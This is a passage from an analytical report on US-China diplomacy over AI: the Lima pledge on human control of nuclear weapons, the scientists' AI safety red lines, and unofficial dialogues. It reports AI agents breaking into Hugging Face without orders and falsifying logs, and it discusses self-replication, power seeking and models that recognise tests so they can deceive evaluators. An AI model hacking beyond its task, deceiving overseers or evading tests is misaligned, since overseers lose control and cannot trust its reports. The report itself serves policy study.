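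The timing partly fits the view that the principle began in the dialogue. The dialogue started in 2019, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote many of its war games, recalled that even the earliest scenarios included AI and nuclear use. But those scenarios don't show that the teams proposed the principle, and Kahl cited no dated document in which they had recommended it before officials took it up. The United States pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons use. Kahl was then at the Pentagon and took over the American team afterwards, so he may well have brought the idea from the government into the dialogue.

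Other outsiders made public suggestions before Lima. On the day of the Geneva talks, Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that strict human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI. A week later, RSIS suggested that the official talks take up the subject. Scharre, however, was asking China to match a pledge the United States had already made.

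The wording is also weak evidence for the claim. "Human control" is such an ordinary phrase that officials could have chosen it on their own. The glossaries of August 2024 define a more specific term, "meaningful human control", which neither summary from Lima uses. Kahl's description of the principle is close to the Lima text, but he gave it two months after the text became public. Forrest's theory is weakened further by the timing of the glossaries, which appeared only three months before the summit, long after officials had begun to discuss the subject.

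The known testimony comes from a participant and a funder. Sullivan was in the best position to credit unofficial talks, but he did not mention them to reporters in Lima and said that he couldn't speak for Beijing's decision-making. His silence proves little, but the Chinese press had less reason to be discreet about a success for Tsinghua University. Yet *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a report on the same January event in the state-run China Daily, praised the glossary and the dialogue without connecting either to the presidents' statement.

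The official record explains the statement quite well. In June 2023 Sullivan suggested that nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of their weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. After Woodside, Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing AI in nuclear command systems with Wang, according to a New York Times passage quoted by Lawfare. By May 2024 the State Department was pressing China and Russia to match the American pledge. Sullivan met Wang for two days that August and then met Xi. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* lists AI safety and risk among the subjects he and Xi discussed. Eleven weeks later Xi agreed to a narrower version of Sullivan's proposal, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the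 rest of the command system.

Unofficial talks may still have made agreement easier. Chinese scholars who had spent years discussing these questions with Americans could tell their ministries what Washington meant by human control and whether the request hid a trap. If so, Brookings and Tsinghua may have to share the credit with another dialogue on AI, which met in August 2024 and included Larry Summers, a former American treasury secretary, and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024). Most likely, American officials supplied the idea and the pressure, Xi decided when to accept the idea, and scholars on both sides made it more familiar in Beijing. Only the scholars' part is undocumented, and the statement would probably have happened without them.

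### After Lima

Sullivan told reporters that he had "no assurances" from the incoming Trump administration, and the official talks lapsed in 2025. In January 2025, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said that the governments might not be ready to discuss military AI directly, and that scholars should go ahead and prepare. She said this less than two months after the presidents met in Lima, so she evidently didn't think they had opened a negotiation. At the same event, Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the dialogue's American members were "still waiting" for China to publish its own. Beijing had thus accepted a principle without explaining publicly how its armed forces would apply it.

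China has been much warier of declarations by larger groups of countries. It supported an early call to action on responsible military AI, as did the United States, but it stayed out of an American-led declaration in November 2023. In September 2024 it also refused to endorse the document from a summit in Seoul, which called for human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later it accepted that principle in Lima. The reporter who asked Sullivan how Beijing's position had changed had the Seoul refusal in mind, but Beijing's position on the principle may not have changed. The Seoul document covered much more than nuclear weapons, and China could have rejected it because of some other part. In Lima, Xi had to accept only one sentence, and he did so as Biden's equal instead of as one of dozens of signatories.

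The United States has since become reluctant too. In 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. Neither the United States nor China did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, said at the summit that weapons must always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race. He also said China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces.

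Jin Liang, a reporter for the newspaper Beijing Daily, thought Washington refused because it wanted to keep its lead and its freedom to deploy new weapons, and Beijing refused because it found the principles vague and feared that the rules would favour countries already ahead. His account of American motives is an outsider's and not quite consistent, since he accuses Washington of avoiding binding rules and then says the declaration has little binding force. He is more revealing about China, which he says is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it.

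Jin also thinks that each government fears promising restraint while the other cheats, and he compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Biden and Xi could avoid that problem in Lima because neither gained anything by letting a machine decide on nuclear war. But both militaries expect to gain from drones that find their own targets, so a promise to limit those drones would need verification, which the Lima statement lacks.

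## The scientists' meetings on AI safety

In March 2024, eight months before Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed much broader limits in the form of five red lines for all AI systems, civilian or military. At their next meeting, they called for research on how one country can check what another is doing, a problem the Lima statement later left open. Diplomats now talk freely of red lines for AI, but no government is known to have adopted the scientists' list.

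### Five meetings

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. This account comes from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

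The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. The forum began inside FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. American foundations have funded at least part of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two more, worth $450,000, for 2025 and 2026.

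| Meeting | Date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, near Oxford | October 2023 | International coordination on advanced AI, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines, and registration of the most powerful models |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Cooperation against AI that deceives people or pursues goals its developers did not intend |
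| London | April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

In Beijing the scientists said developers should have to show, through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the red lines. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its rules met global standards, as judged by an international audit. In Venice they specified that developers would make their case to authorities in their own countries. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an international body could later set standards and verify that each country applied them.

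The London meeting, held at the Royal Society, dealt with a more immediate danger. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would acquire some of the hacking abilities of states. They asked the United States and China in particular to coordinate (full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). They proposed that governments and developers set legally binding thresholds at which a model must be tested and its release delayed. They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Yao and Zhang signed even though the delays would mostly affect Chinese companies, which publish the leading open-weight models.

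### Could a test show that a red line had been crossed?

The scientists called their list incomplete and promised to add to it. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

1. (autonomous replication or improvement) "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance";
2. (power seeking) "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence";
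3. (assisting weapon development) "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", nor may it "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention";
4. (cyberattacks) "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
5. (deception) "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is "to cross any of the preceding red lines".

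Copying is the easiest of these to test. Researchers give a model control of one computer and see whether it can get itself running on another. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) explains that, to do this without help, the model must hack the second machine, copy over its own parameters and supporting software, and start the copy. In an earlier experiment cited in that paper, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba succeeded 70 per cent of the time when it had direct access to the second machine. Other researchers test the steps separately and combine the results, as in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026). If failures at different steps are unrelated, a model that completes each of five steps 90 per cent of the time would complete all five 59 per cent of the time.

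In December 2024 Chinese researchers claimed in a paper's title that frontier AI had already passed "the self-replicating red line". Whether they were right depends on what counts as approval and assistance. Researchers who tell a model to copy itself have approved the copying, and if they also supply the second computer, they have assisted it. Besides skill, a model needs access to its own parameters. An open-weight model can easily find them because anyone can download them, while a closed model would first have to steal them from its developer.

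"Improve itself" is much harder to define, because programmers already use AI models to help build the next ones. A company could also comply by having an employee approve every step without understanding it. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the runaway progress people fear.

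The line on power seeking concerns actions, so a single event could prove a breach if people agreed on what "unduly" means. Testers could count the computers, money or access rights a system acquires beyond what its task requires. But an agent repairing a company's database might reasonably give itself an administrator's rights for an hour. If it still had them a week later, engineers might disagree about whether that was power seeking or an oversight.

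To test whether a model helps people make weapons, researchers compare people who use it with people who have only the internet. If 20 people in 100 can plan a laboratory procedure without the model and 30 can with it, the model has raised the success rate by half, but nobody has said whether that is "substantial". Researchers also can't safely run the test to the end, because the last step would be to make a weapon. The London signatories wrote that controlled studies already show "substantial virology uplift" in planning laboratory work. Their use of "substantial" suggests that models may be close to the third line, although planning a procedure is a long way from designing a weapon.

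For cyberattacks, testers can run a model on a practice network, as the British institute did, and estimate the damage it would have done to a real one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a real company without being told to, so only the size of the loss is open to dispute. Three months earlier, the London signatories had written that some frontier systems could carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. That is very close to saying that models had crossed the fourth red line, but their statement never mentions the red lines.

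The fifth line, on deception, is the hardest to test, because a model that consistently misleads its testers will pass. If testers catch a model deceiving them, they have shown only that it does not succeed consistently. Repeating the test may not help much. Ten tests that each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive model would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time, but a model that can recognise a test will behave well in all ten. The agents at Hugging Face tried to deceive people by falsifying logs, but they did not cross this line because they were found out. Researchers could tell a model to mislead colleagues who don't know about the instruction, which would measure its ability to deceive but not its inclination to. Although this line comes last on the list, it matters more than that suggests, because no one could trust the tests for the other four once a model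 had crossed it.

### Where the ideas went

The official text that most closely matches the scientists' red lines is a ministers' statement from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. Ministers from 27 countries listed deception among the severe risks, along with "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval". The phrase "explicit human approval" also appears in the first red line, and it is unusual enough to suggest borrowing. But Anthropic had already made replication a trigger for stricter safeguards in 2023, so the ministers' advisers could have taken the idea from the companies. No official is on record as crediting the scientists. China did not join the statement.

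In Seoul, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, as The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. Brian Tse, the head of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, also used the word "intolerable" when he called for international red lines at the summit. OpenAI's later safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes most of the Beijing list. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement, replication and "sandbagging", which means behaving differently in a test than in real use. But when a model reaches a company's threshold, the company usually adds safeguards and carries on, whereas a red line rules the ability out. Anthropic has moved away from the first Beijing red line, on replication.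 In 2024 it reduced replication from a trigger for a particular level of safeguards to a "checkpoint", and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for that level.

The best evidence that the meetings' ideas were taken up in China comes from technical work. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for self-replication, among other risks. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the laboratory's head, Zhou Bowen, with all four founders of IDAIS on the steering committee of another scientific exchange, so the idea could easily have reached the laboratory. Chinese regulation offers weaker evidence. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons,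 but that the committee removed this from a later draft.

Xi called in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The phrase is general enough that it could have come from many sources other than the scientists. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* is the only account of direct access, reporting that the scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials on the second day in Beijing and that the officials were enthusiastic. It does not name the officials, and FAR.AI was then the organiser's parent body.

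The phrase "red lines" has spread more widely than the list. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians signed an appeal for global red lines. *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (Jackson, 2025) gives mass surveillance as one of their examples. At the United Nations in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities for AI. By then the phrase could refer to almost any serious objection to AI, which made it easier to endorse but less useful to a negotiator.

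Of the scientists' statements, the London one has the timing that most suggests influence on the governments. Less than a month after that meeting, Bessent said that the official talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But both groups may have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had given them reason to worry about hackers that spring. The scientists' focus had also moved closer to that of the governments. In 2024 they wrote mainly about what AI might do by itself, and in 2026 about what criminals and terrorists might do with it, which is easier for two rival states to discuss.

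### Research that rivals could share

The two countries would struggle to agree that a model had crossed a line if they tested for it differently. But sharing tests is risky because they can reveal how to make a model more capable. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered four dangers of joint research. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets such as the weak points of a power grid, or let a rival plant a hidden flaw. They then weighed these dangers for four kinds of work.

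| Kind of work | Example | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a rival builds a flaw into the checking tool |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre | A rival uses it to build dangerous models or tampers with it |
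| Evaluations | A test of hacking ability | The test reveals secrets or ways to improve a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. An inspector who confirms that a training run used a stated number of chips doesn't learn how to build a better model. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

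Evaluations are riskier to share because testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques can also be used to improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tests, and developers later built the instruction into some of their models. Rivals can share tests for false or biased answers more safely than tests for hacking or weapons, but the third and fourth red lines depend on the hacking and weapons tests. The London signatories avoided this difficulty by asking each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, while sharing warnings about actual threats.

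These judgements rest on reasoning rather than measurement. The 22 authors include Bengio and two members of the Safe AI Forum, but none gives a Chinese affiliation, so they are partly guessing what Chinese officials would consider too sensitive to share.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects that already concern both countries. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. They read the documents line by line, in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or the form of regulation discussed. Two of the researchers rated the agreement on each subject. Agreement was strong on the risks of unreliable systems and of telling users too little about how a system works, and on using AI to improve safety and consulting outsiders. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model testing and outside audits,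 and weak on privacy and legal liability.

A difference in testing helps to explain the moderate scores. A Chinese institute linked to the industry ministry tested what models would reveal about hazardous chemicals, but classed such information as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under American policy, the test was how much a model adds to a person's ability to make a weapon. A model that refuses forbidden questions could therefore pass the Chinese test but fail the American one if it answers a series of harmless-looking questions. Chinese and American experts could explain this difference to each other in an afternoon without revealing anything sensitive.

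The American half of the study is out of date. Of its 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The researchers also did not measure how consistently different readers would classify the same passage. Their ratings are a reasonable basis for choosing subjects for a first meeting, but a poor guide to what the current US government would accept.

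### Checking an AI agreement

Imperfect inspections can make restraint worthwhile, as the earlier games showed, but only if they catch most cheating. Researchers have proposed counting chips, inspecting data centres and checking individual training runs.

Secret data centres would be hard to find, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves. This is easier because few factories can make the best ones, but manufacturers have already sold millions, and nobody knows how many have been smuggled. Even if a register covered 99 per cent of two million H800s, the missing 20,000 could repeat the final training of DeepSeek's V3 in about six days. A developer could also divide the training among many small sites. As algorithms improve, a secret project needs fewer chips, so a register that is good enough today may not be in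 three years.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let companies keep running existing models but not train large new ones, so inspectors at a declared data centre would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. They would monitor chip use continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check well enough. One proposed safeguard is to slow the links between chips, because training needs faster links than running a finished model. The American rule of 2022 set a mild limit of this kind, but DeepSeek still trained V3. A treaty could set a much lower limit, but no one has shown how low it would have to be. Continuous inspection could also expose a site's security arrangements, so companies and armed forces would have good reason to resist it.

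A developer could instead prove something about a particular training run, such as which data or how much compute it used, ideally without handing over the model. Bucknall and colleagues say that the technology for checking compute is at an early stage, and that existing mathematical methods of proving what software will do are inadequate for language models. Even a perfect proof would cover only the run that the developer declared, so it would be of little use without a chip count showing that no other large run was possible. If rivals built the checking tools together, one could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

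A very capable AI might also find ways to defeat the checks, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats as an unsolved problem. The paper also lists methods that need early research, which is a good reason to start that work before governments want a treaty. There is also a political reason to start early. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views Concordia AI summarised in May 2026, said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. Chinese officials would more easily trust a checking tool that Chinese scientists had helped design.

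### Whom the signatories speak for

One objection to IDAIS is that its members already agreed before they met. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, reported "remarkable agreement", according to Silicon UK. This agreement is less impressive if the organisers invited people who were already worried. Many of the same scientists also sign other appeals, so several statements may be worth little more than one.

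The signatories don't speak for the people who make the decisions. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that neither China's leaders nor the founders of its AI companies publicly treat AI as a threat to human existence. Because they have less computing power, they expect rapid AI self-improvement to be far off, and they worry more about social unrest and politically embarrassing answers from AI. When Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development that month, both Washington and Beijing rejected the idea, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

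Still, the Chinese members are not outsiders at home. Yao heads two parts of Tsinghua University, so officials can hardly dismiss him as a foreign campaigner. Scientific evidence has also reached people who advise the state. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. This does not show that IDAIS changed anyone's mind, since Bengio's report carries weight with governments independently of IDAIS.

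IDAIS publishes only what everyone present was willing to sign, so officials cannot learn from its five statements where Chinese and Western scientists disagree, whether about open-weight models, inspections or how soon to expect the danger. Admirers compare the series with Pugwash, but Pugwash was useful partly because people argued there, as members of the Soviet delegation did over missile defence in 1967.

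## Meetings of companies, former officials and trade experts

The scientists who drew up the red lines cannot make companies or armies respect them. Other unofficial meetings have included people closer to those decisions, such as company staff, retired generals, chip manufacturers and serving officials. A September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review counted a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions of AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. The four in the table differ mainly in who attended and how much they published.

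| Meeting | Who attended | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, July and October 2023 | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, and experts from Chinese state-backed institutions | None known |
| Thailand, May 2024 | Former officers and officials, and technical experts | 22 practices for testing military AI |
| Beijing, October 2025 | Former officials, scholars and people from industry | Recommendations to both governments |
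| Beijing, August 2026 | Chinese government agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society | None known |

### Company staff in Geneva

The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates conflicts, arranged the two Geneva meetings. Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, citing unnamed participants. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the participants wanted to discuss the risks, encourage investment in safety research and eventually find a scientific path to developing more advanced AI safely.

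One source told the Financial Times that international standards were impossible without an agreement between "this group of actors", and that others would be easier to persuade afterwards. But the group didn't include the companies that would have had to carry out such an agreement in China. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* noted that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu took no part. The Chinese scholars could explain their government's thinking but couldn't promise that any Chinese developer would run a safety test.

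Secrecy made it easier for the companies to attend but harder for them to defend themselves later. Cohen's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) described the meetings as covert diplomacy with a university backed by the Chinese Communist Party. The three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment, so they had no published account of their own to counter this description. A negotiator said that the organisers had told White House, British and Chinese officials about the meetings beforehand. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) went further and reported that the three governments supported the talks, but an official who hears about a private meeting without objecting has not necessarily endorsed it.

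Firstpost also reported that the talks contributed to a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and to the British AI summit that November. The UN claim is hard to believe without more evidence, because the first Geneva meeting took place in the same month. The British summit came later, but outsiders have no text from the Geneva talks to compare with what governments said at the summit. The participants planned further talks on making AI systems obey laws and social norms, but it is not publicly known whether they held them.

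### Contact between laboratories since 2023

Most of the contact made public since then has gone through intermediaries. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI in Beijing briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account of the visit, which also reports that Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's questions.

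Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. The first question is about *p*, the probability in the trust dilemma that the other side will hold back. Concordia's staff can estimate it better than most Americans, since they know the Chinese scientists and read the policy documents as they appear. But they have to keep working in Beijing, so they may be reluctant to tell foreigners that a particular Chinese company is careless.

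Companies can make similar promises without meeting, as Singer (2025) described in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, but they have to communicate to warn each other of an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, a detailed account of how they got out of the test could have helped a Chinese developer. It might also have shown a competitor how to build more capable agents, so companies have good reason to agree in advance on what a warning should contain.

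The governments have their own reasons to want such exchanges. Before the official talks of September 2026, American officials suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026). A commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, points out that no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents, and that the leading companies in both countries don't supply what an incident channel would need. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends bringing in companies and technical bodies to fill such gaps. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American weapons laboratory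 Sandia National Laboratories, lists unofficial dialogues with industry among the next steps. Sandia's own exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists had ended a quarter of a century earlier.

American companies are awkward partners for unofficial diplomacy because they also lobby against their Chinese competitors. In May 2026 Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* By November OpenAI reportedly supported a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips and equipment. Researchers at Fudan University noted that Anthropic published a report on loopholes in the chip controls on 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing.

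A company can sincerely want both common safety rules and a larger American lead. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thought that many of the companies' safety views were genuine and that cheaper models had made the companies commercially vulnerable. A Chinese developer who receives an invitation from one of these companies cannot easily tell which motive is behind it.

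### Former officers in Thailand

The participants in the Thailand meeting had less commercial interest at stake. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an unnamed former senior official described their work in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They did not name the organisers, which were very probably the non-profit INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The INHR and CNAS dialogue produced a paper on the same subject that December and also had a working group on AI and biology in Thailand that month.

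The series had begun discussing AI in about 2018. According to the former official, the Chinese participants liked to start with broad principles, and the Americans used exercises to show them why principles were not enough. One exercise involved two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot, and the weapon's owners say that the algorithm made a mistake. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe the owners unless they had tested the weapon carefully and could explain how it worked.

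Around 2020 the group worked on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The code may be the draft that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, published from a two-year consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. The group then turned to testing, and the Americans hoped to finish a set of standards in Thailand.

One of the standards dealt with the problem from the exercise. After a fatal accident, neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapon. The group therefore wanted rules for how each country investigates its own accidents, so that a rival could trust it to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The finished text, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), is weaker and says only that governments and international agencies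 "should consider establishing standards" for investigating serious incidents.

Some of the other 21 practices are more definite. Testers should use conditions as close as possible to real operations, and should look for new hazards before an army moves a system to a different setting. An army that had tested a drone over desert would have to examine it again before flying it over the sea. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, which sets out the practices, acknowledges that armies often lack data on enemy targets and lets them add synthetic data. This is sensible, but synthetic data will include only the enemy tricks that testers have already thought of.

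Much of this is ordinary good engineering, and no government has to follow it. Still, experts from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and elsewhere spent almost two years agreeing on it, and officials could use it as a first draft of a military agreement. The American participants could also take it directly to the Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, whom they met before leaving for Thailand and planned to see again afterwards.

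One participant claimed a larger success, saying that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the 2023 Woodside summit without Track 2 dialogues to make officials comfortable with such a complicated subject. His claim fails the third test because he was unnamed and was speaking about work he took part in. Biden and Xi also probably didn't need prompting, since ChatGPT had made AI a subject of public argument a year before the summit. Former officials may well have helped their old colleagues prepare for it.

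### What the trade experts recommended

The dialogue on the digital economy is the only one of the four to address both chips and AI safety in a single published text. The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China–U.S. Green Fund held the dialogue's eighth round in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, while Trump and Xi were agreeing on their truce in South Korea. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association and an executive from a silicon wafer maker.

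In *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), an agreement from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the Americans acknowledged that China's rare-earth controls affected their chip and defence industries. The Chinese acknowledged that the controls could reduce China's market share. Both sides thought full decoupling would be "unbearable".

Most of the specific requests were directed at Washington. The participants wanted it to replace broad chip restrictions with permits for uses that don't threaten national security, and to ease visas for Chinese researchers in chips and AI. They also proposed projects in the United States with Chinese companies, such as batteries for AI data centres and robots for factories. They wanted China to treat rare earths and magnets much as the United States would treat chips. They asked both countries to respect intellectual property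 and avoid excess production, though these requests reflect American complaints about China. They also proposed that the two governments set up a joint technical body to explain which exports need a licence and how a company can get off a control list.

An American official could object that the American list was longer. A Chinese participant could answer that Washington had imposed more of the restrictions, and the Chinese side did describe the rare-earth controls as a response to American ones. The permit idea has a more serious problem, because a chip that helps design medicines can also help find military targets. The participants suggested using technology to trace goods through the supply chain, which might show where a chip is but not what its owner is doing with it.

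| Recommendation | Who would have to move | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for chips with harmless uses | United States | Washington began case-by-case licences for the H200 in January, and restricted chip rentals abroad in November |
| A similar system for rare earths | China | Beijing kept its licences and prolonged the suspension of its ban on three other metals |
| Official talks on AI safety | Both | Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart them |
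| A dialogue between leading laboratories on loss of control | Both | American officials proposed that laboratories share information about cyberattacks |

The H200 licences seem to match the participants' idea most closely, and the participants had predicted that Washington would allow some chips below the leading edge. But the agreement also mentions an American levy on H200 sales, which Trump did not allow until December 2025. Unless the participants meant the weaker H20, they finished the text after his decision became public, so the date on its cover does not show that their idea came first. The licences also differ from the reform the participants had in mind because they came with conditions meant to keep China behind.

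American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the revival of official talks (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). That explains the revival better than the earlier recommendation does, since many people had recommended such talks after the first round lapsed.

Other American policy moved away from the recommendations. By May 2026 a House committee had advanced a bill to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. In November the United States and nine allies signed a declaration in San Francisco on securing the AI supply chain against China. Maxwell also cites a Reuters report that officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

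On AI, the participants proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. This promise is specific and valuable, but hard to enforce because attackers hide their identity. It would also need a clause on accidents. Otherwise, the US government could say it had kept the promise even if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

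They also wanted tests that each country could interpret without adopting the other's standards. The two countries can use different scales as long as they measure the same thing, but the Chinese and American tests on hazardous chemicals showed that they sometimes don't. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the difficulty because it means both safety and security, and a Chinese official may also use it to cover censorship or social stability.

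The most original proposal was a dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts that would be "not subject to bilateral pressures". It would bring together the developers who were missing from Geneva. The dialogue probably could not be free of political pressure, because Washington could intervene as suddenly as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, and Chinese companies have even less room to defy their government. The laboratories could more realistically ask both governments for permission to discuss a short list of subjects.

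### When serving officials attend

The Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026 was the third in a series that began in 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarises a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, says the agenda covered political trust, trade, and cooperation in AI and other technologies. The summary mentions Chinese government agencies and local authorities, but the only American participant it names is the Asia Society, a non-profit. If no American officials came, the Chinese participants heard only from people outside the US government, although the Americans could learn directly what Chinese agencies were willing to say.

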